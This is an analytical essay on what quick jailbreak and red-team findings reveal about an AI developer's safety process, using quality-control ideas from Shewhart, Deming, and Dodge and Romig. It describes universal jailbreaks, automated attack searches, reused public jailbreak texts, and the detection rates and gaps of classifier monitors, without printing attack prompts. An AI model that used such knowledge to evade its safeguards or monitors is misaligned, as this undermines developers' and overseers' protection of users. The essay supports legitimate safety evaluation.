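# What easy red-team findings reveal about an AI developer's safety process

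## Red-teaming, jailbreaks and late findings

Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. The name comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes the Prussian army's *Kriegsspiel* of 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. American security agencies brought the practice to computer systems in the 1980s, and AI developers later adopted it. With a chatbot or an AI agent, it mostly means sending prompts, by hand or with software, to see whether the model gives help that its developer meant it to withhold. Developers do this before they release a model, and outsiders do it both before and after release.

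Outsiders often succeed, sometimes quickly. In February 2026 AIM Intelligence, a security company in Seoul, claimed in an announcement that it had bypassed the safety mechanisms of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 within 30 minutes of the model's release. CIO Influence published the announcement as *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes*. SC Media reported that at least three groups claimed to have broken OpenAI's GPT-5 within a day of its release in 2025, although a spokesperson said the model had undergone about 5,000 hours of red-teaming.

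If an outsider breaks a new model in half an hour, the developer's earlier work may have been poor, since half an hour of looking would have found the flaw. It is also possible that every model has flaws, and that with so many people trying on release day, somebody was bound to find one. Which explanation is more likely depends largely on what exactly the outsiders broke and what the developer had already done about it.

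### Prompts, findings and misuse

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring conversations. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards. People use the word loosely, for events that vary widely in seriousness.

The smallest red-team finding is a single prompt that draws an answer the developer wanted to prevent. The result may be luck, because a model can answer the same prompt differently the next time. The answer may also be wrong, or freely available in a library. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, the company disputed an allegation that someone had jailbroken the model with a prompt, SecurityWeek reported. Fable 5 passes requests in sensitive areas to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a screenshot of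 an alarming answer does not establish which model wrote it.

A finding is one confirmed weakness that somebody has reproduced and checked against the developer's policy. Many successful prompts can belong to one finding. The red team at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has used software to send a model thousands of questions until it gave way, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). If a few hundred of those questions work for the same reason, they reveal one weakness for the team to report and the developer to repair.

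Some findings are universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain without a redesign for each. Testers use different thresholds. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI, requires success on more than three quarters of a domain's harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, describes a first screen that requires forbidden output on "multiple examples", followed by longer tests of the attack. AISI found a universal jailbreak in the earlier GPT-5.5 that met all of these standards. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

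OpenAI cares most about reusable jailbreaks because serious cyber misuse takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. Without a reusable jailbreak, an attacker has to find a new one at every step, which takes effort and makes the model's work worse.

Real misuse differs from a jailbreak that only testers have used, which has hurt nobody. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Misuse does not always need a jailbreak. OpenAI warns in its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra that a user can combine individually permissible steps into a harmful whole.

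### From threat model to release

The GPT-5.6 card, from July 2026, sets out the stages of safeguard work in enough detail to follow a weakness through them.

The work starts with a threat model, which describes the expected attackers' goals, resources and knowledge of the system. A mistake here is hard to catch later because developers don't build defences or tests against attackers they haven't imagined. Developers also use the threat model to decide which failures to tolerate. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI concentrated on universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain and was "comparatively less concerned" with jailbreaks that work for only one task. An outsider who extracts a single forbidden answer may therefore have found a kind of failure that OpenAI had knowingly given low priority. Two months later, for the more capable Astra, OpenAI still prioritised reusable attacks but also considered single-task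 failures that enable an important step towards severe harm.

The model then learns to refuse during training. Weaknesses arise at this stage partly because a model that refuses more dangerous requests also tends to refuse more innocent ones, so developers have to balance the two. On a set of severe biology prompts, the main GPT-5.6 model, Sol, scored 0.943 for safe answers, a little below its predecessor's 0.958, while its score for not refusing harmless biology questions rose from 0.917 to 0.989. OpenAI reported the drop in safety as a slight regression and released the model, so it knew about this weakness and accepted it. The weakness was not inevitable, since Astra later scored 0.998 for safe answers and 0.978 for not refusing harmless questions.

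OpenAI places filters and monitors around the trained model. A fast classifier picks out conversations on dangerous topics, and a second model checks those and blocks the worst answers. In the larger models, another set of classifiers monitors the network's internal activity and can pause an answer while the model is still writing it. On a test set that OpenAI made deliberately hard, the combined system flagged 94.8% of the risky biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber ones. The model itself might still have refused the cases that the system missed.

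Two safeguards that miss the same harms may be no better than one. For this reason, OpenAI trains its models' refusals on biology separately from its classifiers. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing safeguards both together and one at a time, since a strong one can hide a weak one.

Internal red-teamers then attack the whole system. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It measured the best one on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attack success rate (the share of attempts, under stated conditions, that get harmful help) was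 10.0%. After repairs it was 0%, though that figure applies only to this one attack. OpenAI caught and fixed a serious weakness before release, and outsiders know about it only because OpenAI published the figures.

Four private red-teaming organisations began testing GPT-5.6 on 3 June and continued for more than a month. OpenAI reports that it mitigated everything they found before launch. AISI also tested the safeguards in several rounds, with OpenAI making repairs in between. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks, but AISI said it expected further testing to surface similar ones. OpenAI released the models anyway, a clear case of a developer releasing with a known kind of weakness still open. Jailbreaks found in the following weeks may have been of the kind AISI expected.

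It can be unclear whether a fix worked. According to The Decoder, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times after AISI reported its GPT-5.5 jailbreak, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking how well the final version held.

Testing continues after release. Developers watch accounts for suspicious patterns and can restrict or ban them. Some also run bounty programmes that pay outsiders to report weaknesses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced a round-the-clock team to handle new findings about Astra. Public reporting is a further stage, but the reports are incomplete. OpenAI's account of its GPT-5.6 safeguards summarises a longer internal document and omits details that might help attackers. Anthropic has also reported internal and external red-teaming of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Outsiders rely mostly on such reports to judge the upstream process, which consists of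 the stages before release: threat modelling, training, building safeguards, internal testing and repair.

Developers should apply what they learn after one release to the next. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI tested it against old jailbreaks, a practice software engineers call regression testing, and found no material regressions. *Security Stress Test* reports that FAR.AI's testers took a jailbreak posted on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 and found that it worked unchanged on the next model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the developer either skipped regression testing or did not act on the results.

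The DeepSeek case is a late finding, meaning that it came at or after the last check before release and an earlier stage could have caught it. It is also an easy finding, because the testers didn't need to invent anything new. Many findings that arrive after release are not late in this sense. For example, it is unreasonable to blame a team for not trying a wholly new kind of attack that someone devised only after release.

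### Testing to improve and testing to judge

Red-teaming refers to two different activities, and the same result can be good or bad news depending on which one produced it.

In the first, the developer wants to find weaknesses and remove them. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, describes the usual sequence for generative AI: gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access, invite them to provoke bad behaviour, and use the evidence to reduce it. A long list of findings is welcome at this point because each weakness can still be fixed easily. Testers get as much inside information as the developer is willing to risk giving them. For GPT-5.6, the outside testers could read the reasoning of the monitor judging their attacks.

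Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming should examine what an organisation did or left undone that could lead to failure in real use, rather than hunt for clever "gotcha" flags. They want organisations to record each finding, rank it by risk, repair it and then check that the repair has not caused new trouble. Without these steps, they argue, red-teaming is a performance. They also say that an organisation need not address every risk its testers identify, so an outsider's discovery that a weakness was already on file does not by itself show that the safety process failed.

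The second activity is testing to decide whether to release or buy a model, or to compare it with its rivals. The version under test should not change, and the conditions should be the same for every model. FAR.AI's leaderboard is an example. Its researchers ran the same attacks on four leading models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest and none against the two strongest. They call the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health", because a model that withstands these attacks may be vulnerable to others.

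The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to make such verdicts more orderly. Its safeguards team proposed five principles that form a step-by-step plan in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* offers an example safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. But there is still no accepted way to tell whether safeguards work or how they compare between models, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI is working with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks. Anthropic has begun a similar effort, outlined in *Redeploying Fable 5*, its account of bringing that model back after a suspension.

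One exercise often serves both purposes, and its numbers then need careful interpretation. The four private organisations that tested Astra found no jailbreak that met the criteria. The first criterion was whether an attack opened up behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid, and the second was how much of the model's ability survived the attack. A tester could therefore have found several successful prompts and still correctly reported nothing.

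Singh and colleagues point out that red-teaming in other fields often exposes gaps in an organisation as well as flaws in its product. But military and security red teams often study the organisation's routines and assumptions directly. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot with prompts sees only the chatbot, and so has to infer anything about its developer.

### Product, process and testers

People are most likely to draw the wrong conclusion about a developer's safety process from easy red-team findings when they don't distinguish between the state of the product, the quality of the process and the effort of the testers.

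The state of the product is how well a particular version's safeguards hold on a particular day, and a patch can change it overnight. The quality of the process is how reliably the developer's way of working produces safeguards that hold, which quality engineers would recognise as a question of process capability. It changes slowly and can't be observed with a single test. The effort of the testers includes their time, money, skill and access.

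Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how much results depend on who does the testing. AISI's experts, who had an inside view of the monitors, found universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 within hours. On the leaderboard FAR.AI published later that month, Sol was one of the two models with no universal jailbreak in any domain. FAR.AI estimated that an attacker using its toolkit would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. The two results can both be true because FAR.AI's headline figures assume a low-effort attacker who recombines known techniques, and OpenAI had made repairs after AISI's reports. Someone who read only one of these results would form a very different opinion of the same safety work depending on which one they read.

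Using the same testers makes results easier to compare, up to a point. In a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's red team compared two models released six months apart. The team broke the first in about 10 minutes, using a public attack it already knew, and the second in more than seven hours. The gap probably reflects a real difference between the products. It does not show that any one developer's process had improved, because the talk did not name the developer of either model, and the team had still broken every model it had tried.

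AIM Intelligence's 30-minute finding on Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to interpret than either of these. If the claim is right, the product was vulnerable on the day of release. But the 30 minutes are counted from the release and exclude the time the team had spent developing its methods on earlier models. What the finding reveals about Anthropic's process depends largely on whether the company's own testers had already tried that kind of attack and, if they had, what the company decided to do about it.

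## Inspection and process capability in quality control

Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories worked on a similar problem in the 1920s. They could reject a bad batch of telephone parts through inspection, or checking finished output for defects. They also wanted to know whether bad parts meant that something had gone wrong in the factory or had occurred by chance while it was working as usual. Walter Shewhart developed control charts to judge the process, and his colleagues Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed sampling tables to judge individual batches. Most red-team results resemble a batch inspection, although people often read them as judgments of the process.

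### Control charts

Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, asked readers to write the letter *a* over and over. The letters never come out identical, however hard the writer tries, but one person's letters stay within a certain range and look different from another person's. Shewhart thought the output of any controlled process varies in the same way, and that past output is enough to predict, within limits, how it will vary.

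Shewhart distinguished two kinds of cause. Chance causes are the many small influences that are always present, such as unevenness in the paper and the pencil. Assignable causes come from outside this background, and an engineer can find and remove them. W. Edwards Deming, a statistician who edited some of Shewhart's later lectures, called them common causes and special causes, the more familiar names today.

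A control chart helps an engineer distinguish special causes of variation from common ones. The engineer plots a measurement over time, such as the fraction of parts that fail inspection each month, and draws limits around the average, usually three standard deviations above and below it. For a fraction defective p in samples of n items, one standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n), so smaller samples have wider limits. A point outside the limits is a reason to look for a special cause, but a point inside them isn't, on its own.

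Shewhart gave a year of inspection results for two types of telephone apparatus. Inspectors checked about 480 pieces a month of one type and about 150 a month of the other. Both types averaged around 1% defective, and each had one month at 3.0% and another at 2.8%. The upper limit for chance variation is about 2.5% with 480 pieces and about 3.3% with 150, so those two months signaled trouble for the first type but were within the range of chance for the second.

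Mathematics cannot guarantee the limits, and Shewhart said that only experience could justify them. As evidence, he cited a trial on about thirty telephone items, in which engineers traced the causes of points outside the limits. Between 1923–24 and late 1926, the proportion in control rose from 68% to 84%, and the average fraction defective fell from 1.4% to 0.8%.

*Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* (Deming, 1971) describes 20 workers doing the same job, whose defect rates varied around 2% and all stayed within the control limits. Blaming the workers with the worst figures was pointless, because the process was stable at 2% and only management could change it. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975), Deming attributed about 85% of trouble to the system and 15% to special causes, though he gave these figures only as an impression from his own experience.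 He added that removing a special cause only returns the process to its usual level, without improving the system.

The distinction at least helps frame the question for AI safeguards. AISI kept finding universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 despite OpenAI's repairs, which looks like a common cause. If so, OpenAI could patch each jailbreak and its methods would still produce more. The configuration problem that stopped AISI from checking the final GPT-5.5 safeguards looks more like a special cause. Both classifications are guesses, however. Deming once asked a company's quality manager how he told the two kinds of trouble apart, and the manager replied, "We rely on our experience." Deming took this as a guarantee that the company would keep having about as much trouble as before.

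### Capability and the specification

A stable process can still be a bad one, as Deming's 20 workers showed. Process capability is how reliably a stable process produces output within its specification. According to Baudin (2023), the term first appeared in Western Electric's 1956 quality control handbook, where it meant only the natural behaviour of a process once engineers had removed unusual disturbances. The handbook did not relate capability to tolerances or give an index for it.

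The modern indices compare the spread of the output with the range that the customer or designer will accept. Let USL and LSL be the upper and lower specification limits, μ the average of the output and σ its standard deviation. NIST's *What is Process Capability?*, from the American standards agency, gives these definitions:

Cp = (USL − LSL) / 6σ

Cpk = min(USL − μ, μ − LSL) / 3σ

Cp is the width of the acceptable range divided by six standard deviations of the process output. If the output follows a normal distribution centred in the acceptable range, a Cp of 1 means that 0.27% of items fall outside the limits, and a Cp of 2 means that about two in a billion do. Cp does not depend on the average, so a very consistent process that makes every part too long can still have a high Cp. Cpk corrects for this by using the distance from the average to the nearer limit.

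In NIST's worked example, the limits are 8 and 20, the average is 16 and the standard deviation is 2. Cp is 12/12, or 1.0. Cpk is 4/6, or about 0.67, because the average is only two standard deviations below the upper limit. About 2.3% of the output would be out of specification, more than eight times the figure for a centred process.

Both indices assume a stable process because μ and σ have to be fixed. If the average drifts from week to week, an engineer can still calculate either index, but the result describes a mixture of several processes and can't be used to predict next week's output. Deming said that a process has an identity only when it is in statistical control. He called any inference without such control "little better than conjecture" in his foreword to Shewhart's *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control* (1939).

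Control limits and specification limits are easy to confuse. Engineers calculate control limits from a process's output to show how it behaves, while specification limits come from outside the process and state what somebody wants from it. A process can stay within its control limits for years while a fixed share of its products fails the specification.

Evidence about the process matters most when nobody can test the product fully. Shewhart's example was the household fuse. The only way to check that a fuse blows at the right current is to blow it, so buyers have to rely on how well the factory has made fuses in the past. Nobody can try every possible prompt on a chatbot either, so it makes sense to want evidence about the developer's process as well as test results.

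### How much a passed inspection proves

*A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) set out a cheap way to decide whether to accept a batch, or lot, and *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) provided tables for factory use. In the simplest plan, an inspector takes n items at random and accepts the lot if no more than c of them are defective. Otherwise, someone inspects all the rest. The buyer chooses a level of defects that would be unacceptable and a "consumer's risk", the chance of accepting a lot that bad. The published tables set this risk at 10%.

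Testing a small sample gives much less protection against bad lots than people tend to expect. Suppose 1% of the items in a large lot are defective, and an inspector tests 50 and accepts the lot only if all 50 are good. Each item has a 99% chance of being good, so the lot passes with probability 0.99^50, or about 61%. To cut that probability to 10%, the inspector would need to test 230 items. Even a lot with 4.5% defective items passes the 50-item test one time in ten.

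Failing a strict test can also be weaker evidence of a bad process than it seems. Dodge and Romig considered a 1,000-item lot whose buyer wants at most a 10% risk of accepting it if 3% of the items are defective. Testing 75 items and allowing no defects meets this requirement, but a producer whose process averages only 0.45% defects would fail 29% of the time. Testing 170 items and allowing two defects protects the buyer equally well, and the same producer would fail only 4% of the time. A rule that fails a model for a single universal jailbreak is a zero-defect plan, so a developer with a fairly good process could still fail it quite often.

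Dodge and Romig wrote that the number of defects in a sample determines what the inspector does next and is not meant to "estimate" the quality of the lot. One sample is an even weaker basis for judging the factory.

Dodge and Romig recommended plotting the results of successive inspections on control charts and showing them to the people in charge of manufacturing. They also found that their procedure gave factories a financial reason to improve, because inspecting every item in a rejected lot was expensive. Later inspection schemes added formal rules for tightening the tests after failures.

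### "You can not inspect quality into a product"

People often attribute this saying to Deming, but he credited it to Dodge. Hunter's *Inspection is too late* traces that credit to page 29 of Deming's *Out of the Crisis*. On page 227 Deming gave a longer version, that quality "must be built into" a product or service, and referred readers back to Dodge. Dodge and Romig's 1941 paper states the same idea more mildly, saying that manufacturers control quality most efficiently "not by the inspection operation itself but by getting at causes". Dodge spent much of his career making inspection work better, so it would be odd to read his saying as an argument for giving inspection up.

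The third of Deming's 14 points for managers was "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality." According to the Institute for Manufacturing's *Deming's 14 points*, he went on to say that companies should remove the need for mass inspection by building quality in from the start. A factory that makes many bad parts and relies on inspectors to remove them pays for both the bad parts and the inspectors, and some bad parts still get through. Deming objected to depending on inspection, but he still wanted inspection data, because managers need them to see whether a process has gone out of control or whether a change has helped.

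Factories kept doing final tests, even in industries that accepted Deming's point. Baudin (2012) notes in *Deming's Point 3 of 14* that nobody now argues against building quality in, but that carmakers still test every engine.

Deming wrote in 1975 that a defective item will inevitably get out now and then despite scrupulous care, so he did not take every defect that reached a customer as proof of negligence. In his view, a manufacturer can do no more than keep its processes in control at the right level and keep records that prove it has done so. By that standard, an AI developer answering an embarrassing jailbreak would need to produce records of its earlier work rather than just say that no model is perfect.

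### Counting what escapes

An escape is a defect that passes a stage meant to catch it. Every late finding is an escape, since by definition an earlier stage could have caught it. The number of late findings depends on three quantities:

late findings = weaknesses introduced × share missed upstream × share the late test catches

Very different processes can produce the same late count. In the example below, Developer A builds carelessly and tests thoroughly, while Developer B builds carefully and tests less well.

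| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses introduced | 200 | 40 |
| Share caught upstream | 95% | 75% |
| Number caught upstream | 190 | 30 |
| Weaknesses left for the late test | 10 | 10 |
| Late findings if the late test catches all | 10 | 10 |
| Late findings if the late test catches half | 5 | 5 |

An outside red team would find the same number of weaknesses in both products, so it could not tell the developers apart. The products may be equally safe when tested, but the developers need different advice. Developer A should find out why it introduces so many weaknesses, and Developer B should improve its tests. Developer A is also more vulnerable to lapses in testing, which is the practical case for Deming's third point. If a rushed schedule lowers the share of weaknesses caught upstream by ten percentage points at both companies, Developer A lets 30 through and Developer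 B only 14.

The last term in the equation depends on the testers. A red team that becomes twice as good at finding weaknesses will report twice as many, even if the developer's work hasn't changed. Less inspection likewise lowers the number reported. Deming knew of a company that reduced its reported defects by getting rid of eight of its ten inspectors. Customers then began returning the defective products.

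To tell Developer A from Developer B, an auditor needs to know how many weaknesses each caught upstream, 190 in one case and 30 in the other. It also helps to know the stage at which each weakness entered and the stage at which it was found, what the developer decided to do about it, and how much testing took place at each stage. Some weaknesses escape through failures of detection, because nobody looked or because a test missed them. Others escape because a manager accepted the risk. Deming visited a plant that recorded how many defective items each worker made but not each worker's total output, so it had "a numerator but no denominator". A list of jailbreaks without a record of the testing behind it has the same flaw.

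Software engineers combine the early and late counts in a measure called defect removal efficiency, the percentage of defects that a team finds and repairs before release. *Software Defect Removal Efficiency* (Jones, 2011) gives the standard calculation. If developers find 90 defects before release and customers report 10 in the first 90 days, the efficiency is 90%. Developer A scores 95% and Developer B 75% if the late test catches everything. If it catches only half, the scores rise to 97% and 86%, because the calculation omits undiscovered weaknesses. Poor testing after release therefore makes the work done before release look better. Estimating the number of undiscovered weaknesses requires separate methods.

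Jones's figures are old, but they give a rough idea of how many defects ordinary testing can miss. American software projects removed about 85% of their defects on average in 2011, and the best removed about 99%. Most individual kinds of testing caught less than half of the defects present. Four successive tests that catch 38%, 40%, 35% and 42% of the defects that reach them will together leave about 14% of the original defects, ignoring any new ones that the repairs introduce. If formal inspections of the design and code catch 85% of defects before testing, far fewer reach the tests.

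Removal efficiency also varied with the origin of the defect. Teams removed 95% of coding errors, but only 77% of errors in the requirements, which describe what the software should do, and 70% of the defects that their own repairs had introduced. A developer's threat model plays a similar role to the requirements, so mistakes in it may be among the most likely to escape.

Defect removal efficiency is a poor way to compare products that have been used by different amounts. Krishnan points out in *Enhancing Defect Removal Efficiency Using Adoption Rate for Released Products* that it ignores both the number of customers and the time a product has been on the market. A famous chatbot may attract more attackers on its first day than an obscure one does in a year, so its developer will get a worse score for the same work. Scores also depend on how long after release defects are counted. Jones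 used 90 days, while a software standards group used 30 and got higher scores. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two months after GPT-5.6, so a 90-day count for GPT-5.6 would have been incomplete when its successor came out.

### Where the analogy with manufacturing fails

Shewhart's statistics describe the scatter among millions of similar parts. A model is one design that its developer copies exactly, so a weakness in one copy is in all of them. Deming recognised this kind of fault in recalls of cars and electrical equipment, which he regarded as signs of faulty design that no amount of care on the production line could overcome. He held management responsible for the recalls, whether it had tested too little, ignored the results or gone ahead "test or no test" to beat a competitor to market.

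The statistics can still work if each answer, rather than each copy, is treated as an item. A score such as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.943 for safe answers is then much like a fraction defective. But the score describes one product, and measuring the process would require treating each release as an item. NIST recommends at least 100 values for a capability study, and a developer with four major releases a year would need 25 years to collect them. The developer would also change its methods many times in those years, so the process would never be stable in Shewhart's sense.

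A more serious difficulty is that attackers choose their own inputs. Dodge and Romig's calculations require a random sample, but an attacker searches for the prompts most likely to make the model fail and reuses any that work. A model that gives a harmful answer to one random prompt in a million might be very safe for ordinary users and easy for an expert to break. For the same reason, nobody can convert the number of jailbreaks a red team finds into a failure rate for ordinary use. Dodge and Romig also assumed that the inspector never overlooks a defect, which no red team could promise.

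The 61% figure also assumes that the 50 items are independent, but weaknesses in a model tend to be correlated. Suppose a tester's 50 prompts are five ideas with ten variations each, and all the variations on an idea succeed or fail together. The tester then learns about as much as from five independent prompts. If each idea has a 1% chance of working, the model passes with probability 0.99^5, or about 95%.

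Correlation between stages also makes the estimated escape rate unreliable. Multiplying the shares of flaws that successive tests miss works only if each test catches its usual share of what the earlier ones missed. If the developer and the outside testers use the same public list of attacks, the outside test will find almost nothing, however many other weaknesses there are, and the multiplication will make the product look much safer than it is.

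There is also no agreed specification limit. Shewhart's 1939 lectures divide quality control into specifying what is wanted, making it, and inspecting it to see whether it meets the specification. AI developers make and inspect their models without a common specification. Even FAR.AI's and OpenAI's thresholds for a universal jailbreak do not set how many such jailbreaks are acceptable or how hard they should be to find. A regulator could set a lower specification limit by requiring, for example, that a certain kind of expert team need at least 40 hours to break a model. One-sided capability indices exist for such limits, but the process would still have to be stable. AISI's red team needed 10 minutes for one model and seven hours for another, and times that far apart are unlikely to follow a normal distribution, so a literal Cpk for a developer's safety work would be falsely precise.

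*You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System*, a 2026 essay on the European Commission's discussion site Futurium, takes the inspection analogy much too far. It argues that red-teaming, evaluations, output filters and training on human feedback are all forms of inspection, and that Deming would have considered such a regime already lost. The essay is right that testers can try only a tiny fraction of the prompts that users will send. An output filter is also a kind of inspection, since it checks every answer and blocks the bad ones. But training on human feedback is part of production, because it changes the model and so affects its later answers.

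The author's alternative is ATLAS, a product from his own team that is supposed to stabilise a model's internal state so that failures never form. He promises models "architecturally incapable" of the failures that red-teamers look for, and leaves the technical detail for another piece. Someone would still have to test the models to find out whether ATLAS works. One reader replied that mature high-stakes industries combine safe design with monitoring and later oversight, which is closer to what Deming recommended and to what carmakers do with engines.

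None of these objections apply to escape analysis, because it doesn't depend on random samples or a normal distribution. An investigator can take a single jailbreak and ask when the weakness arose, which stages should have caught it and why they didn't. For example, no statistics are needed to see from the old jailbreak that still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro that something went wrong earlier in the process.

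Comparisons across releases are also still useful, provided that they involve one developer and similar tests. If the same team, with the same budget and access, needs longer to break each new model from a company, the company's safeguards are probably getting better. A few releases are too few to set proper control limits, but they are enough for a simple plot over time. Keeping the tests comparable is difficult because developers train against attacks they know about, so an unchanged test gets easier to pass even if the model remains just as vulnerable to new attacks. If the testers update their methods, a worse result may only mean that the testers have improved. They can partly address these problems by running both the old and new attacks on the old model and its successor.

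## What makes a finding easy

A finding is easy if it took little time, money, skill or invention. These often go together, but someone who calls a jailbreak easy may mean only one of them. For example, AIM Intelligence focused on time in its announcement about Claude Opus 4.6, while FAR.AI's leaderboard ranks models by how much money it takes to jailbreak them.

### Time, money, skill and invention

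How easy a weakness is to find depends partly on who is looking and on what other people have already published. Suppose an expert spends six months devising a new attack, breaks a model with it and publishes the text. The next day, anyone can copy the text and break the same model in a few minutes for a few cents, even though the weakness hasn't changed.

Hardware certifiers have a formal way to rate how difficult an attack is. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives separate ratings for the time an attack takes and the expertise, product knowledge and access it requires. It also distinguishes the effort needed to identify an attack from the effort needed to carry it out afterwards, for instance with a published script. Smart-card evaluators make the same distinction, according to the industry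 standards body GlobalPlatform (2026). The general method of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, combines the two.

In these schemes, ease also determines which attacks count against a product. *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from Sweden's defence procurement agency (FMV), says that an evaluation for resistance to "Basic" attackers does not consider attacks that need a "Moderate" attacker or better. AI developers have no agreed levels of this kind, so a jailbreak that took specialists a month can embarrass them as much as one that took an amateur an afternoon. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, that grades how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. Ease of deployment is closer to the effort of exploiting a flaw than to the effort of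 identifying it.

A quick finding can also be original. Christey (2007), in *Unforgivable Vulnerabilities*, gives the example of format-string flaws, a type of software bug that was rare in 2001 and well known by 2007. A tester might have found one within five minutes in either year, but no one could fairly have expected the developer to know about it in 2001.

Conversely, some published attacks are expensive to run. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) left out a group of powerful public attacks because running them at scale would have cost too much. They also found that skill can substitute for money. They assembled 1,000 attacks at random from mostly public components, and an experienced red-teamer assembled 500 more by hand. On the two models that were jailbroken, the red-teamer's smaller set produced more universal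 jailbreaks than the random set, about six times as many on one model and thirteen times as many on the other.

FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro show how much the time a finding takes can depend on other people's earlier work. *Security Stress Test* reports that a jailbreak copied from social media took about 15 minutes of effort, not counting the time its original author spent on it. Two others took 45 and 150 minutes. All three worked on more than 99% of requests, so their success rates barely distinguish them.

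### Why known methods reveal the most about process

A finding that required no new method gives the most direct evidence about the developer's safety process. The developer could have tested for a method that was public before the model's release, but not for one devised afterwards. A finding that took little time or money suggests that the developer had the resources to look for it, but this matters only if the developer could have known what to look for. A low skill requirement mainly affects how many people could misuse the weakness.

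Christey's definition of an "unforgivable" vulnerability also gives more weight to whether a type of flaw was already well known than to how quickly it can be found. He lists five criteria: precedence (many other developers have made the mistake), documentation (books and articles describe it), obviousness, simplicity of the attack, and whether a tester could find the flaw within five minutes. An unforgivable flaw must meet the first two and at least two of the other three. Being quick to find is therefore not enough to make a flaw unforgivable, and a flaw that takes an hour to find can still qualify.

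Testing models against known attack methods is also routine. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a public safety index that includes a test of whether models' refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. If an outside benchmarking company can run such a test on other companies' models, a developer can run one on its own.

"Known" is harder to define. A tester may copy a public prompt word for word, reword a public idea, or combine several public ideas in a way nobody has tried. Timm and colleagues mostly adapted public methods rather than copying them, because developers tend to patch widely circulated prompts. Their 67 components can form more than 100 million valid combinations, so a developer could reasonably object that it can't try them all.

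A developer doesn't need to try every combination to find a common weakness. If one combination in 20 works, a developer that tries 59 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. If one in a million works, it would need about three million tries for the same chance. It is therefore fair to expect a developer to find common weaknesses, even if no one has published the exact combination, but much less fair to expect it to find rare ones.

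Sometimes no such judgment is necessary. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that one short text, reused unchanged, raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 0.3% to as much as 99.4%. Copying the text takes almost no skill, and FAR.AI had already described the same kind of attack six months earlier in its DeepSeek tests.

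### Hours, queries, compute and dollars

Testers measure ease in different units, each of which leaves something out.

Expert hours to first success are the most intuitive measure of how easy a finding was, and they include the human labour that other measures tend to miss. They leave out the testers' experience, software and work on earlier models. Readers can't always tell from a report whether five people working for two hours count as two hours or ten. Christey points out that the effort needed to find a flaw varies widely with the researcher's skills and tools, so hours from different teams are hard to compare.

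The number of queries is easier to check because software can log it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses a closely related measure, the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. On its chemical-weapons test in November 2026, this chance was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would need about 18 tries on average for the first and 71 for the second. Query counts don't measure how much thought went into each query or the risk of getting caught, which grows with the number of suspicious requests an attacker sends from one account.

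Some queries also take far more computation than others, so *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures the computation behind an attack. The idea comes from classical security, where engineers judge a system by its work factor, the amount of computation needed to break it. Running a language model takes roughly 2NL arithmetic operations, where N is the model's number of parameters and L is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that it processes. The researchers add up the operations for the target model, any other model that helps write the attack, and the model that judges the answers. They then report the average computation per request at which half of the harmful requests have succeeded.

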